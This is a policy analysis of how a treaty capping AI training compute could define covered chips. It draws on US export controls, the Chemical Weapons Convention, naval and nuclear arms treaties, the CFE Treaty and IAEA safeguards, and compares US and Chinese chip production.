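An inspector can determine a chip's performance before it leaves the factory, and can usually tell what it is marketed for by the time it is sold. Its use is unknown until someone installs it, and can change at any time afterwards. US export controls use all three definitions, so they show how each works in practice.

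### The data-center marketing test

ECCN 3A090 exempts a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added this exemption in 2023 so that the entry would not cover more and more ordinary chips as hardware improved. The exemption did not apply to the RTX 4090 gaming card, whose TPP was already above 4,800.

Exporters can send gaming cards above 4,800 abroad under the Notified Advanced Computing license exception, but data-center chips in 3A090.a cannot use it, under *Part 740* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules. For a shipment to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first delivery. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale and can refuse the exception. It never applies to military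 users. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year.

Two cards built on the same die design can therefore be treated very differently. NVIDIA uses one die design for the RTX 4070 gaming card and the L4 data-center card, and another for the RTX 4090 and the L40S. The ratings below follow from NVIDIA's published specifications.

| Card | Market | TPP | Performance density | Export to China under the 2023 rule |
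|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 | Gaming | 1,866 | 6.3 | Outside 3A090 |
| L4 | Data centers | 1,936 | 6.6 | License needed, presumption of denial |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | License needed unless BIS accepts a notification |
| L40S | Data centers | 5,864 | 9.6 | License needed, presumption of denial |

The L4 has twice the RTX 4070's memory and a cooler made for servers, so its purpose is visible in the hardware. But the two cards' TPP differs by less than 4 percent. At 30 percent utilization, about 900 of either card have enough arithmetic capacity to perform 10^24 FLOP in a year.

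A marketing test also gives the maker control over much of the evidence. A company can remove the word "server" from a brochure, and a reseller can build gaming cards into servers without the maker's involvement. BIS seems to have found its own wording too loose, because the rule that introduced the exemption also asked the public how to define these chips more specifically. Under a treaty, governments would have a further reason to accept labels that favor their own chipmakers.

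Desktop machines for AI developers are hard to classify under this test because their makers sell them for AI work but not for data centers. One participant in the drafting of MIRI's treaty expects the GPUs in these machines to count as AI chips, because they are often within a factor of three of data-center GPUs on most measures. The participant could accept a ban on the best consumer GPUs but thinks banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. The drafters largely left the definition to a future technical body, and the participant has only weak views on what it should cover.

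Leaving the details to specialists makes sense for specifications, which they can measure. It works less well for purpose, because engineers have no special expertise in judging whether a manufacturer has described a chip's purpose honestly or how much inconvenience to gamers is acceptable. The treaty itself would have to specify which harms the specialist body should avoid.

### Supercomputer end uses

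A separate US control depends on how an item will be used. Exporters need a license for goods that they know will help to build, operate or repair a supercomputer in China or another embargoed country, even if the goods would otherwise need none. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 TFLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 by 20 metres with a three-metre ceiling.

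About 1,500 H100s would reach the limit, based on NVIDIA's published 64-bit rate for the chip's matrix units. These chips would need about eight and a half months to perform 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 30 percent utilization. The control therefore covers machines that matter for AI training, although officials wrote it with other kinds of arithmetic in mind.

One company complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the control could block the sale of a standard laptop if someone used it in a supercomputer. BIS replied that the definition of a supercomputer already had clear technical limits. Those limits apply to the finished machine, but the complaint was about its parts. A use-based rule can cover almost any component, so it can be far too broad for suppliers and still miss a machine whose purpose they do not know.

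Another company pointed out that an operator could start below the limit and quietly add hardware from other suppliers, leaving an exporter's signed statement about the original installation out of date. BIS answered that it did not expect exporters to collect statements from every computer user in China, only to assess the information they receive in the normal course of business. BIS also said it would add organizations linked to supercomputers to its Entity List of foreign organizations subject to extra license requirements, so the use-based control came to depend partly on that list.

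Treaty inspectors could enter the building, which most exporters cannot do, but they would have to return often enough to notice upgrades. They would also need a wider definition of a machine, like the one in MIRI's draft, because the BIS definition excludes computers that work together over the internet across long distances.

BIS also has doubts about this definition. It asked whether commercial data centers would increasingly count as supercomputers, and what criteria could distinguish them from machines that support foreign governments. That distinction matters less for a cap on training, because the cap applies to a run no matter who pays for it.

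### Lists and a general rule for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a specification with a rule based on purpose. Its three schedules list chemicals and chemical families that are subject to declaration and inspection. The strictest schedule includes nerve agents with almost no peaceful use. The most lenient schedule includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use to make plastics.

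The general purpose criterion covers toxic chemicals that are not on the schedules. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but a state that fills bombs with it breaks the Convention. The schedules did not list the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after their use in an attack in the English city of Salisbury, but the criterion already made it illegal to use them as weapons.

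Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to go, and the general rule prevents a chemist from escaping the ban by inventing a molecule that no schedule lists.

A chip treaty could use the same structure, and a training cap already supplies much of the general rule. If the cap applies to every training run, anyone who exceeds it violates the treaty, even on uncovered chips. The definition of covered chips then works like a schedule and determines who must declare hardware and admit inspectors. Drafters could also borrow the test of types and quantities. A warehouse holding 5,000 gaming cards joined by fast links, with no retail customers and no plausible commercial use, would then justify an inquiry even though none of the cards was covered.

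The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker on evidence. A government that wants to turn industrial phosgene into weapons needs munitions, filling equipment and storage, which inspectors can look for. A data center can switch from weather forecasting to training a language model by loading different software. The chips look the same, and the operator can later delete the program and carry the model away on a storage drive. A general rule would therefore make hidden training illegal but do little to help inspectors find it.

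Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, but none did so in the Convention's first 25 years. Chip inspectors would therefore probably need routine access to large sites, so that a visit would not require one government to accuse another.

### Reading the use of a chip, or restricting it

Even full knowledge of a computation may not reveal its purpose. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that looks for weaknesses in a computer system. The chip performs the same work whether the system's owner runs the model to repair the weaknesses or an attacker runs it to exploit them. They conclude that hardware cannot simply detect malicious use.

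A training cap is easier to check because the size of a run does not depend on anyone's motive, though that size is still hard to establish from outside. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably classify a chip's work from measurements such as power consumption if a well-resourced state wanted to deceive them. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, since inspectors could record the readings that known programs produce and compare later readings with them.

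The alternative is to restrict the hardware so that it suits only permitted uses. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to everything else. Users could still send questions to a finished model and receive text, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to train a model across several of them. BIS invited similar proposals in 2023 and raised the possibility of exempting such products from 3A090. Its example was a set of up to 256 accelerators whose communication with the outside was capped at 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction, with tamperproof keys to identify the members of the set.

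This converts a question about use into a specification that inspectors can test. But whether the exemption is safe depends on the training cap. At 30 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 256 H100s with no outside connection would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months. They would need more than four years to reach 10^25 FLOP, though 256 B200s would need less than two. Drafters would have to shrink the set as chips improved, and advances in low-bandwidth training would make the limit on outside links less effective.

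Aarne and Petrie consider a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A security processor would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and could prove claims about the chip's work or block forbidden computations. Governments would have to decide which chips need one. Comprehensive deployment would put the device on all new data-center chips above a performance threshold. Targeted deployment would select chips by their intended use or user, such as those exported to distrusted countries or used in the data centers that train the most powerful models.

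Targeted deployment needs far fewer devices. If the devices were very scarce, developers could use them only to test finished models in a way that other countries could verify. But the devices would not show what work was done in other data centers, and an owner willing to break the rules could move the work to ordinary chips. Governments might therefore still suspect one another of secret training.

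Fitting the device to every chip that meets the specification would leave less hardware outside the system. An owner with no interest in AI could prove, for example, that the chips ran no AI programs or only small ones, without revealing anything else. This is the better design for a treaty with a worldwide training cap, because the specification determines which chips get the device and their actual use determines what further duties apply. But it depends on technology that rival states do not yet trust, and older chips would have to be counted and, where possible, retrofitted.

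Aarne and Petrie would still probably exempt consumer cards. To make that safer, they suggest a small tax on general-purpose capability or fast networking, which would encourage makers to sell restricted consumer chips like those in game consoles. Distributors could also be required to show that the buyers of a random sample of cards were ordinary consumers. With either measure, the exemption would still be based on purpose, but there would be evidence of that purpose other than the maker's label.

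### A presumption with exemptions

Drafters could combine the three definitions. The treaty would cover every chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 unless a joint body had released it. A published list would show which known models were covered. The owner of any other covered chip could apply for lighter duties by proving what the chip was for.

Each part has a precedent in export law. Foundries must already presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise in one of three ways. Under the January 2026 licensing rule (Federal Register, 2026), applicants must certify, with supporting data, that their chips are below the performance limits. Lists can also make a broad rule easier to apply. The 2022 controls covered any item elsewhere on the control list that matched the performance of 3A090 or 4A090. After exporters said this was confusing, BIS named the nine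 other entries that could contain such items.

The presumption covers both the RTX 4070 and the L4, so they are a good first test. Millions of gamers cannot each apply for an exemption, so the list would have to exempt the whole RTX 4070 model. The L4 would stay covered, and its owners would have to justify any exemption. A limit on groups of chips could stop a buyer from exploiting this difference by amassing RTX 4070s. Under MIRI's revised definition, for example, 107 RTX 4070s in one place exceed the memory limit and form a covered cluster.

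Server CPUs that reach the threshold would also need to be released by name. NVIDIA's L2, with a TPP of 1,544, falls below the threshold. The joint body could add it to the list of covered models, but a maker could then sell a slightly different chip under a new name. Because a list will always trail new products, the treaty has to rely mainly on the presumption, and the threshold should be fairly low. Aarne and Petrie favor a comparatively low threshold for registering data-center chips because a registry costs little and makes it easier to add oversight later.

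Large scientific users are a harder case. A weather service with 2,000 H100s could show inspectors its forecasting software, its schedule and years of published results. All of this might be true on the day of the visit, but at 30 percent utilization the same chips could then reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three weeks, or 10^25 in about six and a half months. A one-year exemption would therefore be unsafe under either cap unless inspectors checked the site in between.

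The equation that links a training cap to a number of chips also gives a rough limit on how many chips an exemption can cover, if the running time is set to the interval between checks. With checks every 90 days, the limit is about 430 H100s for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 4,300 for 10^25 and 430,000 for 10^27. This assumes that each check would reveal a run in progress and that the owner could not combine the chips with others elsewhere. An exemption should therefore reduce monitoring but keep the chips on the register, and it should lapse if the owner moves or sells them.

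Military sites may be unable to use the procedure, since proving what their chips do could reveal secrets. The joint body would then have to keep those chips fully covered or exempt them on trust, and rivals would have good reason to object to an exemption. A security processor that could prove a narrow claim about the chips' use would be most useful at these sites.

The hybrid also needs staff who can decide applications promptly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to extend the deadline for chip designers seeking approved status to December 31, 2026, and an international body would face many more kinds of applicant. While applications waited, the treaty would burden owners who posed no danger. As exemptions accumulated, it would increasingly risk missing hardware that mattered, especially if governments sponsored applications from their own companies. Members could limit this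 risk by publishing the total TPP of exempt chips in each country and counting it against the national allowance for uncovered hardware.

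## How arms control treaties define the equipment they limit

Negotiators have already faced these choices with warships, missiles, tanks and nuclear material. Arms control specialists use the term "treaty-limited equipment" for the items that a treaty defines, counts and limits. Each agreement below defined such equipment, and governments soon tested the limits of most of those definitions.

| Agreement | Line it drew | What fell outside | Status in late 2026 |
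|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Capital ships: over 10,000 tons or guns over 8 inches | Cruisers, and carriers of 10,000 tons or less | Expired at the end of 1936 |
| London Naval Treaty, 1930 | Carriers of any size, tonnage totals for cruisers | Warships of 600 tons or less | Expired at the end of 1936, except for rules on submarine warfare |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | "Heavy" missiles, with no agreed definition | The Soviet SS-19 missile | Lapsed in 1977 |
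| SALT II, 1979 | Heavy bombers, listed by name | The Soviet Backfire bomber | Never entered into force |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), 1990 | Battle tanks: 16.5 tonnes and a 75 mm gun | Look-alike vehicles | Russia withdrew in 2023 and NATO members suspended it |
| START, 1991 | New missile types: measured differences from declared ones | Minor modifications | Expired in 2009; its successor, New START, expired in February 2026 |
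| IAEA safeguards agreements, from the early 1970s | Nuclear material | Small quantities, up to a national total | In force in more than 180 states |

These treaties ended more because of politics than because of poor definitions. For example, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, Russia suspended the CFE Treaty on December 12, 2007. It did so during a wider quarrel with NATO, after the treaty's definition of a tank had worked for 17 years.

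### Warships built to the limit

The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could each have. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000. A warship counted towards the total if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers a navy could build below those thresholds.

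The negotiators defined "standard displacement" to include the crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel or spare boiler water, so every navy weighed its ships in the same condition. This precise definition did not remove the incentive to build up to the limit. In 1922 the largest modern cruisers were Britain's Hawkins class, at just under 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, and most cruisers were far smaller. Within a few years all five navies had ordered cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, so the upper limit became the standard design, much as NVIDIA's H20 sits just under an export threshold. Some ships exceeded the treaty limit, including Italy's Zara class, at more than 11,000 tons.

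The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a separate limit on each country's total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but it defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Japan had already used about two thirds of its 81,000-ton allowance on two large carriers. In 1929 it laid down the Ryūjō, with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons, which would not have counted toward the limit. During construction the navy decided that the ship would carry too few aircraft and added a second hangar, which made it top-heavy.

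A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruisers in 1927. In the 1930 London treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan redefined aircraft carriers to include ships of any displacement. They also accepted limits on the total tonnage of their cruisers, with one limit for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches and another for the rest. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits.

Designers then fitted their ships to the new limits. Japan built the Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns, so the ships counted as light cruisers, but designed them to take 8-inch turrets, which it installed after the treaty expired. Japan also designed the Chidori-class torpedo boats to fall under the 600-ton exemption while carrying about half a destroyer's armament. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in 1934.

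This history is a strong argument for capping the total below a threshold as well as above it. Some exemption is unavoidable, but exempting ships under 600 tons does less harm than exempting those under 10,000, because ships built to fit the lower limit are weak. If a compute treaty sets a national allowance for uncovered chips, the limit below which chips are not counted at all should likewise be low enough that chips designed to fit under it add little computing power.

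### Heavy missiles and the Backfire bomber

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The two sides could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation announced that it would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile in service, the Soviet SS-11, but the Soviet delegation did not accept this definition.

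The Soviet Union then deployed a new missile, the SS-19, in converted SS-11 silos. By most estimates, it had at least 50 percent more volume than the SS-11 and could carry about three times the payload. American critics called the deployment a violation, but a statement by one delegation could not bind the other side.

The agreement's limit on silos was also loose. The parties had agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent, without settling whether they could increase both the diameter and the depth. A 15 percent increase in both raises the volume by 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52). SALT II replaced this rule with a limit of 32 percent on volume, which corresponds to a 15 percent increase in diameter alone. Similarly, if a compute treaty let makers raise both a chip's clock speed and its number of arithmetic units by 15 percent without reclassification,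 the chip's TPP could rise by 32 percent.

SALT II also defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, payload) than the heaviest light missile in service when the treaty was signed. That missile was the SS-19, so the design that had caused the dispute became the benchmark. The US government similarly used the H20 as the benchmark for export licenses in 2025. An existing product is a convenient standard, but it lets a side that has already built up to the limit keep what it built.

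The Backfire was harder to classify because its range depended on its speed, its altitude and whether it refueled in the air. The Soviet Union called it a medium-range bomber, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether it could reach the United States. SALT II listed existing heavy bombers by name and left the Backfire out. In exchange, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, assured President Jimmy Carter in writing that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft intercontinental range or raise its production rate, which Brezhnev confirmed was 30 a year.

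How much a chip contributes to training also depends on factors that aren't on its datasheet, such as the links between machines and the owner's software. If negotiators can't agree whether the treaty should cover a borderline chip, they could leave it out but cap its annual production. The cap would at least limit the damage if the side more worried about the chip turned out to be right.

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, relied more heavily on measurement. It defined a heavy missile as one with a launch weight of more than 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight of more than 4,350 kilograms. It also attributed a fixed number of warheads to each declared type of missile, so the parties needed to know when a modified missile became a new type. A missile counted as a new type if it had a different number of stages or a different propellant, if its launch weight or length changed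 by at least 10 percent, or if the diameter of its first stage changed by at least 5 percent. It also counted if its throw-weight increased by at least 21 percent and the length of its first stage changed by at least 5 percent.

The treaty compared each missile with the types already declared, not with its own latest version. A party therefore could not avoid declaring a new type by redesigning a missile in steps of 9 percent, since two such increases add up to almost 19 percent. A compute treaty could copy this rule by defining a new chip type as one whose TPP, memory bandwidth or die area differs by at least 10 percent from that of every model on its list.

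START's criteria also suited inspectors, who could measure lengths and diameters on site. Baker notes that on-site inspections under the American-Soviet and American-Russian arms treaties mostly involved simple measurement, and finds no known major failure in START or New START verification.

### What counts as a tank

The CFE Treaty limited five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each have 20,000 battle tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 2,000 attack helicopters and 6,800 combat aircraft there. The 22 signatories took 20 months to negotiate the treaty.

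The treaty defines a battle tank in three steps. It first describes a self-propelled armored fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, good protection and high cross-country mobility that is not mainly meant to carry troops. It then specifies that a battle tank runs on tracks, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through a full circle. Unladen weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable armor, so an army can't change a vehicle's classification by unloading it. Finally, the treaty extends the definition to future wheeled vehicles that meet the other criteria. Negotiators wanted this extension to cover the Centauro, a wheeled vehicle that Italy was then developing.

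The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which includes a legal analysis for the Senate, explains that the general description takes precedence over the numbers. If a country built a vehicle that did a tank's job using a more capable gun with a calibre below 75 millimetres, the other parties could raise this in the Joint Consultative Group, a committee of all the signatories. The group could then change the numbers to cover the vehicle.

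A compute treaty could use the same order, first describing an AI accelerator as a chip that can contribute materially to training large models, then giving a TPP threshold as the usual test. A chip that met the description but not the threshold would go to a joint committee. The CFE committee needed consensus, though, so the government whose army had the new vehicle could block the change. A chip maker's government would probably have an even stronger commercial reason to object.

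The treaty also removed much of the incentive to build vehicles just under the weight threshold for tanks. A vehicle of at least 6 tonnes with a gun of 75 millimetres or more counted as a "heavy armament combat vehicle" if it fitted none of the other definitions. Each alliance could have only 1,500 of these, against 20,000 tanks. An army that trimmed a tank to 16 tonnes would have moved it into a category with a much smaller quota. The Washington treaty, by contrast, set no quota for cruisers.

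### Lists and look-alikes

The Protocol on Existing Types named the models that each definition covered when the treaty was signed, so inspectors did not have to weigh every vehicle. The countries also exchanged photographs and technical data for each type. A country had to notify the others when a new type or version entered service, and the lists then had to include it within 60 days.

Under the "type rule", every version of a listed type counted unless the protocol made an exception. The State Department's commentary, published with its notes on *Article XXII*, gives the example of the American M-60 tank, whose single entry on the list covers the M-60A1, the M-60A3 and all other variants.

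A type rule for chips could refer to the die design. If a treaty listed the design used in the H100, it would cover every product made from that design, including the H800 and the H20, whatever the maker had disabled. The maker would have to ask for an exception and could not claim one by keeping a chip below a performance threshold. Applied strictly, though, the rule would also cover harmless products. Listing the L4's die design, for example, would cover millions of RTX 4070 gaming cards built on it.

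The CFE negotiators had a similar problem with ambulances, command posts and artillery tractors, many of which shared a chassis with armored troop carriers. They exempted ambulances and created a category of "look-alikes" for the others. A look-alike resembled a troop carrier or infantry fighting vehicle from the outside, but had no gun of 20 millimetres or more and no room for an infantry squad. Countries had to report their look-alikes and open them to inspection, but could have any number of them.

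Each exception covered only the version listed in the protocol. The protocol listed a command version of the Soviet BTR-40 troop carrier as a look-alike, so the limits did not apply to it. Every other version of the BTR-40 counted toward the limits, even if it could no longer carry troops.

The MT-LB, a Soviet armored vehicle, was hard to place in this category. Some units used it to carry troops, but most MT-LBs towed anti-tank guns, and Soviet negotiators wanted the treaty to exempt all of them. The compromise allowed the Soviet Union to turn an MT-LB into a look-alike by removing the seats on the left side and welding ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The Soviet Union reported that only 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs still counted as troop carriers. This modest change to the interior kept the other 87 percent outside the limits, although they remained open to inspection.

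A compute treaty could treat gaming cards as look-alikes. Makers would report how many they sold of each model, and inspectors could visit anyone who held an unusual number, but the treaty would not limit ownership. The physical evidence would be much weaker than with the MT-LB, because an inspector can see welded racks by looking inside the vehicle but can't tell by looking at a chip whether some of its circuits are disabled.

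### Equipment moved to the navy

The treaty counted every tank, gun, aircraft or other item of the five kinds that was in the area it covered, unless one of seven exceptions applied. The exceptions included items that were in museums, being manufactured, in transit for up to seven days, or used only for research and development.

A country could use the exceptions only in line with its "normal practices". The State Department's commentary on *Article III* gives the example of a country that has always had about 50 tanks for research and suddenly declares 500. Other countries could reject the claim, and the country seeking the exemption would bear the burden of proof. Some exceptions also had a ceiling. For instance, each country's internal security forces could keep no more than 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles outside the limits.

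A compute treaty would benefit from both features. An operator that exempted 500 chips for weather forecasting and later claimed an exemption for 5,000 would have to explain the increase, and a ceiling would limit the damage if the explanation was false.

When the Soviet Union signed the treaty, its declaration left out more than 6,000 items, including the weapons of three divisions that its army had transferred to coastal defense and naval infantry units. A corrected declaration in February 1991 still left out almost 5,500, most of them in naval units and the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's nuclear missiles. Soviet officials argued that the treaty did not apply to these organizations. The other 21 signatories replied that the counting rule covered weapons in the area regardless of which service held them.

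The US government refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the two sides settled the matter. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Pentagon officials mostly saw the transfer as "plain old chiseling" by the Soviet military. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. 'Half a Loaf' on European Arms Treaty* reported that the Soviet Union offered in March to count half of the disputed weapons, which did not satisfy Washington.

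The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) settled the dispute on June 14. It let the navy keep its equipment up to a fixed ceiling but committed the Soviet Union to equal cuts elsewhere, of 933 tanks, 1,725 armored combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. The Strategic Rocket Forces kept 1,701 armored troop carriers outside the treaty's totals, under a separate ceiling. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains that neither side had to give up its reading of the rule, but the Soviet Union agreed that such weapons would normally count no matter which service held them.

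A definition that depends on who owns a chip would allow the same maneuver, because a government could transfer a data center from a ministry of science to an intelligence agency without moving any servers. The duty should therefore apply to a chip regardless of who owns it, with any exemption for military sites written into the treaty and capped in number. The CFE signatories capped a similar exemption for combat aircraft that navies based permanently on land. As *Inspections and Verification* describes, a political declaration left these aircraft outside the treaty's limits but allowed each alliance only 430, with no more than 400 in any one country.

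The treaty left another gap by limiting equipment only within a set area. Soviet figures show that the number of the country's tanks, artillery pieces and armored vehicles in that area fell by more than half between July 1988 and the signing in November 1990, largely because the army moved equipment east of the Urals. The Soviet Union later made a political pledge, outside the treaty, to destroy or convert 14,500 of those items. Chips are far easier to move than tanks, so the members of a compute treaty would need to record their stocks before the text is final. Otherwise, owners could ship hardware to countries that had not joined.

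### One kilogram of nuclear material

The IAEA's safeguards system is the closest precedent for limiting items below a threshold, because small amounts of nuclear material add up. Twenty small lots of plutonium can supply one bomb, just as many weak chips can train one model, whereas light armored vehicles can't be combined into a battle tank.

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for safeguards agreements for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, the agency must exempt nuclear material from safeguards at a state's request, as long as the state's exempt total stays within fixed limits. The limits are one kilogram of special fissionable material (which includes plutonium and enriched uranium), ten tonnes of natural uranium, and 20 tonnes of thorium.

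A kilogram of reactor fuel is much less dangerous than a kilogram of plutonium, so the agency weights each material before adding it to the total. Enrichment, e, is the share of the uranium that consists of the isotopes useful for a chain reaction, chiefly uranium-235:

- plutonium counts at its full weight
- uranium with an enrichment of 20 percent or more counts as weight × e
- uranium below 20 percent, but above the natural level, counts as weight × 5 × e²

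A state therefore uses up its allowance with one kilogram of plutonium, 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, 5 kilograms enriched to 20 percent, or 125 kilograms enriched to 4 percent, a typical level for power-reactor fuel. Both uranium formulas give the same result at exactly 20 percent, so a state gains almost nothing by enriching to just below that level.

Members of a compute treaty could weight uncovered chips in a similar way. With a coverage threshold of 1,600 TPP, each uncovered chip could count as TPP² ÷ 1,600. A chip just below the threshold would count almost in full, a graphics card with a TPP of 1,000 would count as 625, and a laptop with a TPP of 320 would count as 64. Ten million such laptops would add about 40,000 H100-equivalents to a country's total, compared with about 202,000 if members added up unweighted TPP.

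This weighting assumes that weak chips are less useful for training than their TPP suggests, because they have less memory and slower links. That is reasonable today, but engineers are getting better at training models over slow connections. The nuclear formula has a firmer basis, since low-enriched uranium must be enriched much further before anyone can use it in a weapon.

INFCIRC/153 has two other provisions that would work well in a compute treaty. First, safeguards apply again to exempt material if a state stores or processes it with safeguarded material. A gaming card could likewise lose its exemption once its owner installed it in a declared data center or linked it to covered chips. Second, exemptions start with a request, so the IAEA knows what it has exempted. A chip below a performance threshold usually leaves no record, so national authorities would have to supply one, as they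 do for nuclear material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Exemption from IAEA safeguards* ties exemptions in the United States to the quantity limits in the country's agreement with the IAEA.

The IAEA was less careful when it relaxed the rules for whole countries. Under a "small quantities protocol", a state could suspend most of its safeguards obligations if its total stock of nuclear material was below the exemption limits and none of it was in a facility. The state did not have to submit an initial report, so the agency had little means of checking that it qualified. In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors called this a weakness and revised the standard text to restore the requirement for an initial report and the agency's right to inspect. A compute treaty that excused countries with few chips from monitoring should still require them to declare how many they have.

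The size of the nuclear exemption, unlike its other features, does not transfer to chips. A state can exempt at most an eighth of the 8 kilograms of plutonium at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that the state could make a bomb. An eighth of the hardware needed for a year-long training run at 30 percent utilization is about 134 H100-equivalents for 10^25 FLOP and 13,400 for 10^27. One million graphics cards with a TPP of 1,000 amount to 63,000 H100-equivalents, or 39,000 with the weighting above, so most large countries would exceed either limit with their gaming computers alone.

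### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference is that there are far more AI chips than weapons limited by the CFE Treaty. The treaty's limits for both alliances add up to 157,600 weapons. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI accelerators, 128 times as many, even without gaming cards. The weapons also belonged to the governments that signed the treaty, which could order their own armies to report and destroy them. Most AI chips belong to companies, so each member would need domestic laws to collect declarations and admit inspectors. IAEA safeguards already apply to privately owned reactors, which is somewhat encouraging, but the whole system covers only about 700 facilities.

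Small errors also matter more in a compute treaty with a strict cap than they did in the CFE Treaty. The 5,500 weapons that the Soviet Union declined to count were about 3.5 percent of the CFE total, too few to change the balance of forces in Europe by much. A compute treaty that missed 3.5 percent of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents would miss about 525,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about ten weeks at 30 percent utilization.

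Weapons also change slowly. Armies that had T-72 tanks when the CFE Treaty was signed still had them when Russia withdrew 33 years later, and a 75-millimetre gun remained a sensible criterion. Under START, a 10 percent change in launch weight made a missile a new type. The peak performance of NVIDIA's data-center chips rises by 10 percent in about ten weeks, at the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured.

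The computation needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling by a factor of about three each year, so an exemption that is safe when members sign a compute treaty could be too large within two or three years. By contrast, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has barely changed since 1972, and the IAEA has never had to lower the one-kilogram exemption.

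## Agreeing on one threshold among states with unequal chip industries

American companies design the fastest AI accelerators, and Taiwanese factories make most of them. China's leading designer, Huawei, sells slower chips in smaller numbers. A single TPP threshold can therefore cover nearly all of the United States' computing power and much less of China's.

### The two industries in 2026

| | United States | China |
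|---|---|---|
| Leading chips and their TPP | NVIDIA B200 (36,000), Google's newest TPUs (about 40,000 on average) | Huawei Ascend 910C (about 12,500), Ascend 910D (perhaps 15,800) |
| Volume | 2 million H100-equivalents of Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone | About 390,000 H100-equivalents in the whole of 2026 |
| Main foreign inputs | Chip fabrication in Taiwan, memory from South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, American accelerators |
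| Share of world AI computing power sold since 2022 | 72 percent | About 10 percent |

The shares are Epoch AI's estimates. The Chinese volume comes from CNAS, which averaged two forecasts after converting them to H100-equivalents by TPP. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, assuming Huawei would use all the high-bandwidth memory China could get. Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of the newer 910D, which CNAS assumed performs about as well as an H100. This method implies roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents from SemiAnalysis's forecast and 550,000 from Bloomberg's. CNAS published its estimate in January 2026 and warned that production could be much higher if China solved its memory shortage.

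American rules would let China import more chips than it makes. The January 2026 licensing rule caps each model's exports to China at half of its US sales. CNAS calculates that this would allow about 890,000 H200s, or 2.3 times estimated Chinese production. (An H200 has the same TPP as an H100.) But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to a US commerce official.

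Sales then rose briefly. izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, citing Reuters, reported that NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H100-generation chips in the quarter to October 25 and then stopped shipping them. At about $31,000 each, roughly the 2025 price of an H100, that is about 77,000 chips.

China also relied on foreign factories for some of its "domestic" chips. According to CNAS, Huawei probably used Sophgo as a front company to obtain nearly three million TSMC-made chips for its Ascend 910B. The United States depends on TSMC too, and on the South Korean company SK Hynix, which has about 60 percent of the world market for high-bandwidth memory.

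### Two states with equal computing power

Suppose two states each own chips with a combined TPP of 3.6 billion, or about 227,500 H100-equivalents. State A has 90,000 chips with a TPP of 36,000 each and 72,000 older ones with a TPP of 5,000 each. State B has 200,000 chips with a TPP of 12,000 each, another 200,000 with a TPP of 4,000 each, and 267,000 with a TPP of 1,500 each.

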